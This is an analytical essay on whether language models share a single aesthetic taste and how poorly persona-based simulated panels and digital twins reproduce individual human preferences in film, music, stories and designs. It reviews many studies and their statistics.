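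Models can also express tastes other than their default. Jee and Shaw gave the four larger models different versions of the question. Asking which film the model prefers, likes more, or finds closer to its taste produced nearly the same ranking, with correlations of about 0.85. Asking which film it would recommend to a general audience produced a very different ranking, with correlations to the others of only about 0.26 to 0.31. One sentence in the prompt can therefore move a model far from its default. But a low correlation doesn't show that the new ranking is closer to what general audiences like, and a model's idea of "a general audience" is still a single taste.

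### Songs, music videos and jokes

Models could all lean towards acclaimed films and still disagree about which works are best. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Machine Taste*, using works by 14 K-pop girl groups. Six versions of audio models compared 373 songs, and 28 versions of vision models compared 278 music videos with the sound removed. Each comparison paired two works by the same group, and each model judged each pair ten times, five in each order. The prompt told the models to act as an experienced critic and devoted fan of the group, so their choices do not quite reflect default tastes, but the role was the same for every model.

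The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. It ranged from 0.47 to 0.77 for the videos and from 0.14 to 0.43 for the songs, depending on the group. These ranges aren't directly comparable, because W depends on the number of rankings. With m unrelated rankings it averages 1/m, which is 0.17 for six models but only 0.04 for 28. A standard formula converts it to the average correlation between two models:

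average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

This gives 0.45 to 0.76 for the videos and −0.04 to 0.31 for the songs, an even sharper contrast than in the W values. One audio model ranked aespa's song "Hold On Tight" second, and two others ranked it last.

The estimates for the students who rated artworks in XPASS-Vis imply a correlation of just under 0.4 between two people's stable tastes. The vision models agree more than that, at 0.45 to 0.76, though for some groups the difference is small, and the comparison is loose because the material is so different. Also, 24 of the 28 model versions belong to the Qwen and InternVL series, so they are far from being 28 independent judges.

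Wang and colleagues compared models' audio and video rankings of the same songs and found almost no correlation (0.06 on average). This is weak evidence against a taste that models share across media, because a good song can have a dull video and different models judged the audio and the video.

The shared visual taste may be related to what audiences like. For three groups, the researchers compared the models' combined ranking with YouTube views about a week after release. The correlations were 0.36, 0.41 and 0.66, and only the last, for aespa, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Budget could explain some of this, because an expensive video probably looks better and gets more promotion.

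*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' taste in jokes with that of individual people. It used *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest card in their hand. The models chose from ten cards in each of 4,947 rounds that people had played online. They picked the same card as the human player in 13% to 18% of rounds, compared with 10% expected by chance. Pairs of models picked the same card as each other in 21% to 45% of rounds.

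Only one person played each round, so the study can't measure how often two people agree or establish that models share a sense of humour that people don't have. Its other results suggest that agreement between people is low. Always picking the card that players choose most often matched the player 19% of the time, and a statistical model trained on human choices reached 20%. Two random players can't agree more often than the best possible prediction is right. If 20% is close to that limit, the models matched an individual player about as well as another player would have, and the unusual result is how often the models agreed with each other.

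Some of that agreement comes from shared preferences for subject matter. Four of the five models chose cards about bodily functions in 31% to 40% of rounds, compared with 21% for people, and they also favoured sexual themes. GPT-5.2 chose both kinds of card much less often than the other models. All five chose cards about politics or identity less often than people did. The models also favoured certain positions in the list, with DeepSeek-V3.2 often taking the third card and Grok 4 the last. Fettach and colleagues say this partly explains the agreement, but they compared answers to differently shuffled lists, so a preference for the third position can't by itself lead two models to the same card.

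### Stories that divide readers but not judges

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 60 pairs of short stories, each pair written from the same premise. One story came from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and the other from an older or sister model without that training. Several human readers, drawn from a group of seven English and psychology students, judged each pair and chose between the stories without knowing which model wrote which. A set of simulated judges scored each story from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as empathy and narrative complexity, and the story with the higher average counted as their choice.

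The judges chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs (98.3%), while readers gave it 55.2% of their votes. GPT-5 got 60% to 63% of readers' votes against GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-R1 got 43% against DeepSeek-V3. The judges preferred DeepSeek-R1 in 19 of 20 pairs.

Part of this contrast is due to the method. The judges' average advantage for the reasoning models was only 0.41 points on the five-point scale, but a small, steady advantage wins nearly every matchup when there is no noise. Comparing individual readers with individual judge setups is fairer. The seven readers each chose the reasoning model's story in 37% to 80% of pairs, while the five judge setups favoured it in 87% to 99% of comparisons, averaged over the five qualities and ignoring ties. Even the setup with the weakest preference was more one-sided than any reader. Three of the five setups used the same model, Llama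 3.1 70B, which makes their agreement less impressive. But the prompts gave the judges different analytical perspectives, and their preferences still varied much less than the readers' did.

The readers barely agreed with one another, averaging 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They probably weren't careless, since most readers' overall choices followed from the qualities they individually cared about, and all seven agreed on a few pairs where one story was clearly better.

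The researchers had picked these judge setups because their scores correlated at 0.64 with average human ratings on an earlier set of 97 stories. Those stories varied widely in quality, with writers ranging from weak early models to humans. This should worry anyone building a panel, because it seems that a judge can agree with people when one story is plainly better and still apply its own taste when two are close. Professionally made films and books are often close in quality. The judges' taste was partly about style, since they gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences. But sentence length can't be the whole explanation, because the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of similar length.

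Judges can also agree because they give almost every story the top score. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected ratings of 100 stories written by people and 100 written by five AI models. Human raters gave the two groups similar scores for creativity, 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5, while the simulated judge gave them 4.90 and 5.00. On six of the eleven qualities rated, including originality and creativity, the simulated judge gave every AI story a 5.

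A panel of such judges would agree about the AI stories but could not tell which was best. Tutone and colleagues used only one judge model, so their result is evidence of compressed scores, not of a taste that several models share. It does show why so many of these studies ask judges to choose between two works. A forced choice reveals a preference that ratings would hide, but it can also make a tiny preference look strong.

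### Evidence that models differ

The best evidence against a single taste comes from judges of photo critiques. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) used photographs that people had posted online for feedback. Four judges saw 600 pairs of critiques, one by a person and one by a model, and chose the critique that would be more useful to the photographer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 agreed on 85.8% of pairs, but GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5 agreed on only 52.4%, barely more than chance. Depending on the judge, critiques by one small model were preferred to the person's in 9% to 81% of pairs.

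Ghiasvand and colleagues asked the judges how similar in substance the two critiques in each pair were, and their ratings correlated at 0.86 on average. The judges understood the critiques similarly but valued them differently, as we would expect if they differed in taste.

Still, most of the disagreement involves GPT-4o, a 2024 model that liked almost any critique written by a model. All four judges placed the strongest models' critiques well above those by small models, and preferred the two best models' critiques to the human ones in most pairs. The two judges that agreed most come from rival companies. These results are consistent with newer models converging, but four judges are too few to establish this, and they judged advice about photographs rather than the photographs themselves.

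A study of science fiction at first seems to offer stronger evidence of variety. In *Subjective Evaluation Profile Analysis of Science Fiction Short Stories*, Otsuka (2025) had six models from May 2025 each score ten stories in seven separate sessions, in the role of a literary critic. A statistical grouping of the 42 sessions found five distinct patterns.

These five patterns are groups of sessions, and one model's sessions can fall into several groups, as those of Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 did. All seven Grok 3 sessions, however, fell into one group of their own, which is good evidence of a distinctive and stable taste. The average correlation between two sessions of the same model was 0.83 for Grok 3, 0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4 and only 0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose ranking was close to random each time. NotebookLM gave identical scores in all seven sessions, which might reflect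 stored answers on Google's side as much as a stable taste.

The design also made disagreement more likely. Otsuka banned tied scores and required a gap of at least ten points between the best and worst story, yet the stories' average scores ran only from 80 to 88. A model that would have given several stories the same score had to rank them anyway, and could easily rank them differently the next time. With only ten stories, a few such swaps change the whole pattern.

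Models also differ in which standards they rate as important. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six models rate the importance of 26 standards that people use to judge creativity. A statistical method sorted the answers perfectly by model. GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast rated 20 of the standards as important, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 11. In a test with 1,103 ideas, the models that rated more standards as important matched human ratings slightly better, with correlations of about 0.5, compared with 0.41 for the model with the fewest important standards.

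All six models still put novelty first, and nearly all gave little weight to context such as brand, fashion and mass-market appeal. When Lyu and colleagues added this kind of information to descriptions of 15 Kickstarter products, people's creativity ratings shifted significantly but the models' ratings hardly changed. Reputation seems to matter a great deal in the film study, but there the models were choosing which famous or acclaimed film they preferred, not rating the creativity of unfamiliar products. A model may well ignore a brand name when rating a product yet rely on decades of film criticism when choosing a film.

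### One aesthetic or several

These studies are better evidence that models share some leanings than that they share a single aesthetic. Models from different companies tend to take the same side when asked to compare broad kinds of work, such as acclaimed films with hits, or reasoning models' stories with those of other models. They agree less on how to rank individual works, and hardly at all on how to rank songs. Changing the medium or the wording of the question can change the ranking almost completely. The shared leanings are unlikely to be a coincidence, since eight models from four companies all lean the same way on films.

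Mixing models in a panel would therefore help less than it might seem. It would add some variety, as GPT-4o certainly would to a Claude panel judging photo critiques. But none of these studies has matched the differences between models to differences between real groups of people, and some of the variety is only noise, as with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the science-fiction stories. Mixing also can't supply a taste that all the models lack. All eight models in the film study preferred the acclaimed films overall, so a panel that combined them would still have too few judges who would rather watch *Cars 2* than *Yojimbo*.

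## What persona prompts do to cultural tastes

The largest test of whether a persona can pull a model away from its default taste concerns music. In *Not-quite-human tastes* (2026), which first appeared as *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues took 9,249 respondents to the 2012 Survey of Public Participation in the Arts, a long-running US survey, and had language models answer the same questions in their place.

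Each respondent became a demographic persona defined by age, sex, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education, household income, and urban or rural residence. For each of 17 genres, the yes-or-no question was whether that person likes to listen to it. An OpenAI model of the GPT-4 generation played each respondent 30 times, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 each did so 15 times, for a total of 554,940 completed questionnaires.

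The personas contain nothing about music, so even a perfect model could not tell which of two 40-year-old white women with the same education and income likes opera. It could still correctly predict how many people like each genre, which genres the same people tend to like, and how tastes differ between groups. The models did badly on all three.

### Judges who like too much

The average respondent likes about four of the 17 genres (24%). The average simulated judge likes about seven on the Claude panel (40%) and about eight on the OpenAI and DeepSeek panels (46%).

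The excess is very uneven. Liking for country, blues, bluegrass, folk, gospel and classic rock rose by at least 26 points on every panel. Hip-hop, alternative rock and electronic music stayed within about five points of the human figures. Reggae, Latin music and a combined category of Asian, African and Middle Eastern music fell a little on all three panels. Overall, liking rose by 9 to 13 points for genres that appear in the US singles chart and by roughly 20 to 30 points for the rest. (The second group includes classic rock, which is the best-liked genre in the survey, so it is not simply a list of minority tastes.)

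The effect on the spread of answers depends on where a genre started. Count each yes as 1 and each no as 0. If a share p of the group says yes, the mean is p, and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is:

variance = p × (1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the group splits evenly, and falls to zero when everyone agrees. Here are four genres on the OpenAI panel:

| | People who like it | Judges who like it | Human variance | Panel variance | Spread ratio |
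|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic rock | 51% | 96% | 0.250 | 0.037 | 0.39 |
| Folk | 19% | 82% | 0.152 | 0.145 | 0.98 |
| Bluegrass | 19% | 71% | 0.152 | 0.207 | 1.17 |
| Reggae | 16% | 7% | 0.135 | 0.065 | 0.69 |

Classic rock is a clear example of taste collapse. People are split almost evenly over it, with 51% saying they like it, while 96% of the judges say they do.

Folk would score almost perfectly on a check of spread, although its average is off by 64 points. The share who like folk rises from the true 19% to 82%, but the variance hardly changes because both figures are about equally far from an even split. On the Claude panel, 45% of judges like folk, which is closer to the truth but gives a variance of 0.248 and a worse spread ratio of 1.27. With yes/no answers, the average fully determines the spread, so a good spread ratio is meaningful only if the average is also right.

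These results only partly support the common claim that simulated panels underrepresent niche tastes. The panels have too few reggae fans, but far too many fans of folk, bluegrass and gospel. For most genres, they include too few people who answer no. A no in this survey may mean indifference as easily as hatred, but someone forecasting the reception of a folk album needs to know about both.

### Which tastes go together

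A niche taste is also a combination of likes and dislikes. To compare these combinations, Ma and colleagues measured the link between each pair of genres with Cramér's V. For two yes/no questions, V is the ordinary correlation without its sign. A value of 0 means that knowing whether someone likes one genre doesn't help predict whether they like the other, and 1 means that it predicts this perfectly.

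Across the 136 pairs of the seventeen genres, the average V is 0.26 for people and 0.25 for the three panels combined, so the judges' tastes look about as structured as human tastes. But the strong links are between different pairs of genres, and the correlation between the human and simulated values is only 0.06. Chance doesn't explain this mismatch, because random resamples of the survey reproduced the human pattern almost exactly.

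In the survey, V between blues and classic rock is 0.40. Given the share of people who like each genre, this implies that about 81% of blues fans like classic rock, compared with 38% of everyone else. On the OpenAI panel, V is 0.06, and nearly all judges like classic rock whether or not they like blues. Over-liking explains part of the drop. When 96% of a panel likes classic rock and 74% likes blues, V can't exceed about 0.34, because so few judges dislike classic rock. Over-liking doesn't explain the rest of the drop, from 0.34 to 0.06.

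For hip-hop and bluegrass, V rises from 0.07 to 0.64 on the same panel. This link must be negative, because with 18% of judges liking hip-hop and 71% liking bluegrass, a positive link could not exceed about 0.30. The figures imply that about 9% of the panel's hip-hop fans like bluegrass, compared with 85% of its other judges. Among real hip-hop fans, the share is between 13% and 24% (the range is wide because V doesn't show whether a link is positive or negative). Simulated hip-hop fans are therefore only somewhat less likely to like bluegrass than real ones. The larger difference is among the other judges, who are much more likely to like bluegrass than real people who aren't hip-hop fans.

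The link between liking folk and liking bluegrass is similar in strength in the survey (0.60) and on the panel (0.65). But about 70% of the judges like both genres, compared with only about 13% of people.

Many other links between genres outside the charts weakened, by 0.10 on average across the three models. The link between classical music and opera fell from 0.44 to 0.26, and the link between Broadway musicals and gospel fell from 0.32 to 0.10. A promoter who used these panels to predict what else opera lovers might buy would get poor predictions, and could not tell this from the average V.

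### Age, class, gender and race

The judges' personas consist of demographic traits, so one might expect the panels to at least show how tastes differ between groups. Ma and colleagues estimated how much each trait changes the chance of liking a genre, holding the other traits constant. The figures below, in percentage points, combine their estimates for people with the average error they found in the simulated answers.

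| | Survey | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men: Broadway | +11 | +56 |
| Women compared with men: pop | +8 | +41 |
| Women compared with men: country | +5 | +1 |
| White people compared with others: bluegrass | +12 | +50 |
| White people compared with others: folk | +10 | +48 |
| White people compared with others: hip-hop | −11 | −43 |
| White people compared with others: jazz | −7 | −40 |
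| White people compared with others: pop | +8 | −17 |
| White people compared with others: gospel | −13 | −6 |

The panels greatly exaggerate most real differences in taste that match a stereotype. In the survey, women are somewhat more likely than men to enjoy Broadway musicals, but on the panels the gap is 56 points. Gospel is an exception, because the panels understate its real association with non-white listeners. Differences that go against a stereotype, such as women's slightly greater liking for country, shrink or reverse on the panels. Pop is more popular with white listeners in the survey but with non-white listeners on the panels.

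Income hardly matters for taste in the survey once the other traits are held constant. On the panels, it matters for 11 of the 17 genres. The effect is largest for classical music, where the income coefficient rises from 0.006 in the survey (statistically indistinguishable from zero) to about 0.10 on the panels. Ma and colleagues compare this to the high and low culture of the mid-twentieth century. An American company planning a concert season from such a panel would aim its classical programme at the rich, even though income hardly matters for the real respondents' taste in classical music.

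The errors for age mostly made genres' audiences look younger than they are. Alternative rock leans very slightly towards younger people in the survey, but about twenty times as strongly on the panels. Older people prefer classic rock, but the panels showed less than half the age difference found in the survey. For blues and gospel, the panels erred in the other direction and exaggerated older people's preference. The results for country and bluegrass were about right.

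A panel can exaggerate the differences between groups while losing the variety of individual taste within them. If nearly every simulated woman likes Broadway musicals and few simulated men do, the panel has hardly any men who love musicals or women who can't stand them. Wallisch and Whritner found that most human disagreement about films has little to do with age or gender. A breakdown by demographic group can therefore make a panel look diverse, because it shows the one kind of variety that the model exaggerates. The same exaggeration affects opinions. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explained about 10% of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles but 60% to 69% of the simulated variation.

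One might expect models to do worst with minority groups, who appear less often in their training text. To test this, Ma and colleagues compared the set of genres each person likes with the set their judges like, using the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (genres that both like / genres that either likes)

If a person likes country, blues and classic rock, and their judge likes country, classic rock, folk and gospel, they share two of the five genres, so the distance is 0.6.

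Minorities did not generally fare worse. With the other traits held constant, the distance was 0.02 greater for white respondents than for others, and it was also greater for richer and better-educated people. Women were the only disadvantaged group to fare worse, by 0.03. But the result for race depended on the type of music. The distance for white respondents was 0.06 smaller than for others in genres that were in the charts, and 0.09 greater in the rest. This may be because, as the table shows, the models gave white judges a love of folk and bluegrass that most white people don't have, and made other judges too fond of hip-hop and reggae.

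The six traits in this comparison, which left out Hispanic ethnicity, together explained only 6% of the variation in distance across all genres, so they only weakly predicted how well the judges matched a person. The measure also deals with one person at a time, so a small average distance for a minority group would not guarantee that its judges differ from one another as much as its members do.

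### Newer models and a different country

Ma and colleagues used models that are now nearly two years old. Tastes may also have changed since the 2012 survey, though hardly enough to take classic rock from 51% to 96%. A more recent South Korean study, Kim and Cho's *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), covers media habits and attitudes to technology rather than taste. It had Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Korean model K-EXAONE each play about 8,000 personas and compared their answers with a national survey.

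Uniform over-liking did not recur. On average across eight services, such as video streaming and social networks, 56% of people use each service, compared with 60% of K-EXAONE's judges and 53% of Gemini's, so a bias towards yes depends on the model. The other faults did recur. Eight attitude scales form 28 pairs, and the links between paired scales in the human data correlated with those in the simulated data at 0.01 for Gemini and 0.35 for K-EXAONE. The spread ratios on these scales were 0.71 for Gemini and 0.85 for K-EXAONE.

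Gemini also associated digital media with the young, underestimating the use of streaming services among people in their sixties by 64 points. The wording of a question can also cause large errors. The survey's question about short videos uses the abbreviation "OTT" (for "over-the-top"), which in Korea suggests subscription services like Netflix. When Kim and Cho removed the term and named YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok instead, the share of Gemini's judges who said they watched short videos rose from 32% to 77%. The music panels may be just as sensitive to a phrase such as "like to listen to", in which case the question's wording, not the persona, causes some of the over-liking.

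### Does invented detail help?

The Korean personas came from a public dataset in which a language model had written a background, hobbies and media interests for each imaginary person. Many people who build panels use similarly detailed personas, hoping that the detail will produce more distinctive tastes. Several studies have directly compared detailed personas with simpler ones.

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, a decision-making style and a personal background, one at a time. Each persona answered the same questions on topics such as advertising, web design and lifestyle. The researchers took the long lists of numbers that represent the model's internal state as it writes and averaged them over each persona's answers. This gave one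 point in space for each persona, and they measured the average distance between the points.

Personas unexpectedly moved closer together with each new attribute. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance between them fell from 14.4 with age and gender alone to 7.6 once education was added, then to 6.3 with decision style and 5.9 with background. The distances in a large Llama model were almost the same. Length was not the cause, since stretching a description from 15 to about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) without adding attributes left the distance roughly unchanged. Some combinations of attributes also kept personas much further apart than others did.

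A smaller distance between personas may be an improvement. The music panels exaggerated gender differences so much that two personas differing only in age and gender may well start too far apart, and extra attributes could be reducing that exaggeration. To find out, we need to compare the personas with real people.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues made such a comparison with ratings of how appealing websites look, the closest of their tasks to artistic taste. They picked pairs of demographic groups whose ratings of the same screenshots differed strongly, then had models rate the screenshots as members of those groups. If the models had captured the differences, the pairs that disagreed most in reality would also have disagreed most in the simulation. The correlation between real and simulated disagreement was between −0.13 and 0.10 for three of the models and −0.37 for GPT-4o, whose simulated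 groups tended to disagree less when the real groups disagreed more.

I put limited weight on the exact values. Choosing only the pairs that disagree most leaves little variation to correlate, and it probably favours small groups whose averages are unreliable. The test also did not compare simple personas with rich ones. Still, the test suggests that the models are poor at identifying which groups differ in visual taste.

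Persona richness did vary in another of their tests, in which panels predicted whether a company's tweet or marketing email would get a high or low response. Panels of age-and-gender personas were right 70% of the time for emails and about 62% for tweets. Panels of detailed customer profiles written by GPT-5.2 were right 59% of the time for emails and 53% for tweets, compared with about 50% for guessing. However, the profiles describe a brand's ideal customers, so these panels may have done worse partly because they represented a narrower audience. Predicting the average response is also a different task from reproducing disagreement.

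*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) better isolates the details that models invent. Its simplest personas had only an age, sex, race and state, sampled from census data. For the next type, a model filled in facts such as income and occupation, mostly from fixed lists. A third type added personality, politics, quirks and leisure activities, and a fourth was a free-form biography. The researchers generated about a million personas with six open models and used them to simulate votes in past US presidential elections and answers to opinion questions.

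The more of a persona a model had invented, the more the simulated election results differed from the real ones. Personas built only from census data came closest. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the biographies and played the characters, the Democratic candidate won every state in the simulated 2024 election. The simulations for 2016 and 2020 were off in similar ways, although the real results were probably in the training data.

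On an extra question about taste, personas with more invented content were more likely to choose *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to this question, so we can't tell which type of persona was closer to a real audience. Still, the shift is in the same direction as the default preference for acclaimed films over hits. A likely reason is that the preferences of the model writing the biographies shape the characters before the film question is asked.

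The biographies also became more positive and more subjective as the amount of invented text grew. They used many words like "love", "proud" and "community" and contained few signs of hardship or failure. A panel of such characters seems unlikely to include people who would strongly dislike a film.

Other research is more mixed. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) takes the opposite position in its subtitle, that a more detailed and realistic profile "is all you need". But it covers simulating personality, which a profile can describe directly. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), leaving out demographic and personality details had no consistent effect on how well models imitated people changing their minds.

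*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) provides the best evidence on visual preferences. It uses 29 tests that organisations had run on UXtweak, the research platform where the researchers also work, in which 2,073 people made 78 choices between designs such as app screens, layouts and illustrations. GPT-4.1's simulated choices differed significantly from the human ones in 44% of cases when the prompt described the participants' demographics, personalities and habits, and in 46% when it described nobody in particular. The added detail made no measurable difference, even though it came partly from the participants' own answers and partly from general population statistics.

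That comparison used prompts that described the whole audience and asked for 20 people's answers at once. Simulating participants one by one, as most panels do, gave far worse results, with choices that differed significantly from the human ones in 91% of cases. Kuric and colleagues measured variety with normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone picks the same design and 1 when the votes split evenly. It averaged 0.86 for people, 0.93 for whole-audience prompts and 0.28 for one-by-one simulations. For a choice between two designs, these values correspond to splits of about 72:28, 65:35 and 95:5.

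Asking for a whole audience at once restores variety, though it adds slightly too much. The model's earlier answers are in its context, so it can make the next one different, whereas separate judges have no way to avoid repeating one another. But this variety may not reflect stable individual tastes. The study doesn't show that the same simulated person would choose consistently from one test to the next, and no simulated participant in either version openly disliked every design on offer, whereas some real participants did. A longer invented biography can't supply a real person's dislikes, which would have to come from a record of what that person has watched, heard or rejected.

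## Accurate averages without individual tastes

The surest way to test whether a simulated judge shares a person's tastes is to ask both the same questions. Researchers call a judge built from one person's records that person's digital twin. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins of 1,784 Americans in 19 new studies. Each twin was GPT-4.1 given a persona containing the person's answers to more than 500 survey questions.

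On average, a twin's answer differed from the person's by about a quarter of the length of the answer scale, for an accuracy of 0.748. Random answers scored 0.629, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.734 with no persona and 0.746 with a demographic persona. Hundreds of survey answers therefore added almost nothing beyond demographics. Most of the twins' accuracy came from what GPT-4.1 had learned about how people in general answer.

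Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern in four public datasets. The first, which they call the Megastudy, is the data from these 19 studies. The second, Twin-2K-500, contains earlier survey answers from the same pool of people. The third, SocSci210, contains 210 social-science experiments, with predictions from a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 170 of them, leaving 40 for testing. The fourth is ANES, a US political survey from 2016, with predictions by GPT-3. Ahn and colleagues call the pattern "item-mean surrogacy", where an item is a single question and the item mean is the average human answer to it. When the questions ask for ratings of creative works, the item mean is the work mean.

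### A baseline with no personal information

The models estimate average human answers fairly well. Across 133 Megastudy questions, the twins' average answers correlated with the human averages at 0.774. If both sets of averages roughly follow a bell curve, the twins' averages would put two randomly chosen questions in the same order as the human averages about 78% of the time.

To test whether the models predicted anything beyond averages, Ahn and colleagues compared them with a simple item-mean baseline, which predicts that each person will give the average of other participants' answers to the same question. Its predictions are practically the same for everyone, so they don't reflect differences between people.

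| | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | Spread ratio | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | 75.8 | 76.9 | 0.63 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 0.58 | 5.3% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 0.49 | 1.8% |
| ANES | 75.3 | 76.6 | 0.99 | 10.8% |

The baseline beats the model in all four datasets. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, but its definition varies between datasets, so scores can only be compared within a row. Some earlier successes look weaker against this baseline. Twin-2K-500 reported that its twins were about 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that test, the twins reached 89.0% of human consistency and the baseline reached 92.6%.

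The comparison is not quite fair, because the baseline needs human answers to the question it predicts. Someone simulating an audience for an unreleased film doesn't have those answers, so the result doesn't show that panels are useless for predicting averages.

Losing to the baseline is also weaker evidence of ignorance than it may seem, since judges who commit themselves to high or low ratings pay heavily when they are wrong. Suppose a panel's work means are exactly right and we measure error by its square. The judges then beat the baseline only if:

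correlation between judges and their people > spread ratio / 2

A panel with a realistic spread needs a correlation above 0.5, and one with a spread ratio of 0.63 still needs more than 0.31. Judges' ratings could reflect some of their people's individual tastes and still fall below these thresholds. To measure how much they reflect, we have to look at the correlation itself, with the averages removed.

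### De-meaned R²

The earlier film example had three simulated judges with the right work means and the right leniency for Ana, Ben and Chloe, but no individual taste. Subtracting each film's mean from all the ratings leaves these deviations:

| | Thriller | Slow drama | Musical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +2 | −2 | +3 |
| Ana's judge | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ben | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ben's judge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
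| Chloe | −3 | +3 | −3 |
| Chloe's judge | −1 | −1 | −1 |

De-meaned R² is the squared correlation between the human deviations and the judges' deviations, pooled over all people and works:

de-meaned R² = (correlation between human and simulated deviations)²

For these three judges the correlation is 0.36, so de-meaned R² is 0.13, or 13%. Perfect predictions would score 100%. Predictions that were always exactly half as far from the mean as the person's rating would also score 100%, because correlation is unaffected by scale. The item-mean baseline scores 0% because it has no deviations to correlate.

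In the four real datasets, de-meaned R² ranges from 1.8% to 10.8%. The highest figure, for ANES, is based on only four questions and comes mainly from two of them, party identification and ideology, where one political fact about a person reveals much about another. For patriotism, de-meaned R² was 0.05%.

Ahn and colleagues subtract the human average from the simulated answers too, so a panel's score drops whenever its average answer to a question is too high or too low. Subtracting the panel's own average instead raises the Megastudy figure only from 4.4% to 5.7%. Peng and colleagues computed the correlation separately for each question. The average was 0.197, which they compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

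### Stable signal and noise

People might simply be erratic, in which case no twin could do much better. Twin-2K-500 can test this because its participants answered some of the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. A deviation from the item mean has two parts:

deviation = stable signal + noise

Only the stable signal persists from one occasion to the next, so the correlation between people's first and second deviations equals the stable share of the variance, which was 61.2%. Because the noise cannot be predicted, even a perfect twin would have an expected de-meaned R² of at most 61.2%. The actual twins reached 5.3%, less than a tenth of that.

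The stable signal can be split further into two parts. One is a person's tendency to give higher or lower answers than others across all questions, which corresponds to leniency. The other is a person's lasting reaction to a particular question, which Ahn and colleagues call the person-by-item signal. When people rate films instead of answering questions, this signal is the individual taste component.

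| | Share of variance in deviations | Recovered by the person's earlier answer | Recovered by the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency | 6.4% | 88% | 32% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 58% | 10% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

The person-by-item signal is about 8.5 times as large as leniency, and the twins recover about a tenth of it. More of the signal can be recovered, since a person's own earlier answer recovers 58% and would recover more if it were not itself noisy.

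These parts closely match the parts of a film rating mathematically, but less closely in practice. A high number on a survey can mean support for a tax on one question and distrust of strangers on the next, so people have little reason to score high on everything. Film ratings all run from bad to good, so a lenient rater is more likely to give high scores throughout.

### When personas carry useful information

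The twins captured individual differences better on policy questions than on unrelated ones. On the ten of Twin-2K-500's 49 questions that asked whether participants supported particular policies, the twins recovered person-by-item signal worth 13.4% of the variance in deviations, out of roughly 56% available. On the 29 questions unrelated to policy, they recovered 0.4%, out of roughly 50%. A persona that includes someone's party and ideology helps a lot in predicting their view of a policy, but apparently very little in predicting most other things.

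Ahn and colleagues point out that this comparison can't show whether the personas lack relevant information or the model fails to use it. They also fitted a conventional statistical model to the same records, and it reached a de-meaned R² of 9.0% in the Megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times the twins' scores. This model was trained on other participants' answers to each question, which the twins were not given, so the comparison is not like for like. But it does show that the records contain useful information that the twins don't use. The statistical model's scores are also far below 61.2%, which suggests that the records lack much of the relevant information.

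Giving models more detail about real people helps somewhat. In the Megastudy, de-meaned R² was 0.1% with no persona, 2.2% with a demographic persona and 4.4% with the full set of survey answers. Switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Pro didn't improve the result. All of these models are now at least a year old, and stronger ones may make better use of the same data.

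Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins' answers were closer to those of GPT-4.1 without a persona than to those of the people they represented. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports the reverse for simulations built from people's own accounts of themselves, which agreed with the participants more often than with the base model. But answers that most people share also count towards this agreement, so it can't replace a test on deviations from the average.

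### The right spread on the wrong people

Most of these panels give answers that vary less than people's. Peng and colleagues found this for digital twins on 154 of 164 outcomes. The exception is the GPT-3 panel for ANES, whose answers varied almost exactly as much as people's but which still did worse than a baseline that gave the same answer for everyone.

A panel can match average ratings without matching individual tastes because shuffling a film's ratings among the judges leaves the average and the spread unchanged. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about experiments in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement*, where a shuffled set of answers would still reproduce the average effect of a treatment.

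When Ahn and colleagues shuffled the Megastudy twins among the participants of each study 10,000 times, de-meaned R² never rose above 0.036%, compared with 4.4% for the correct pairing. The twins therefore carry some information about the individuals they represent, but a buyer who checked only averages and spreads could not tell the real panel from a shuffled one. Correcting the spread does not guarantee that a panel captures individual tastes either. A fine-tuned version of the twins came much closer to the human spread but recovered less of the person-by-item signal.

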